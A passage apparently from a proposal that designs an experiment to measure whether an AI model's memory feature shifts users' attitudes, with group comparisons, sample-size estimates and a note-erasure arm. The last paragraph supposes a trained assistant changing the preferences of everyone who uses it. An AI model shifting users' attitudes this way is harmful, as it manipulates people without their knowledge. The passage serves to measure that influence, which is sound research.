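At week 12, the researchers would compare people with and without memory to measure how much influence the unpersonalized option prevents in a new user. At week 24, they would compare people who had turned memory off with people who never had it. If memory had moved an attitude by 0.10 standard deviations by week 12, a gap of 0.10 between the week 24 groups would mean that turning memory off had reversed none of the effect, and a gap of 0.05 would mean that half the effect had gone.

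Detecting a remaining gap of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 6,300 people in each of the four groups. If people's first answers correlated with their later ones at 0.7, adjusting for the first answers would cut that to about 3,200. The company could also let participants change the setting back, while still analyzing them in the group they were originally assigned to. It would then learn how many people keep memory when it is on by default and how many turn it on when it isn't, an uptake figure nobody has published.

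A fifth group could keep memory on but have all the assistant's notes about them erased at week 12. If the assistant then answered these people as it would a new user, but their attitudes stayed as they were at week 12, the lasting change would be in the people rather than in the notes. If the assistant wrote much the same notes again within a week, that would suggest how much of their old profile users supply again just by talking.

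Even a large experiment of this kind could find no difference between memory on and memory off while the assistant was changing the preferences of everyone in it, because all the groups would be talking to the same trained model.
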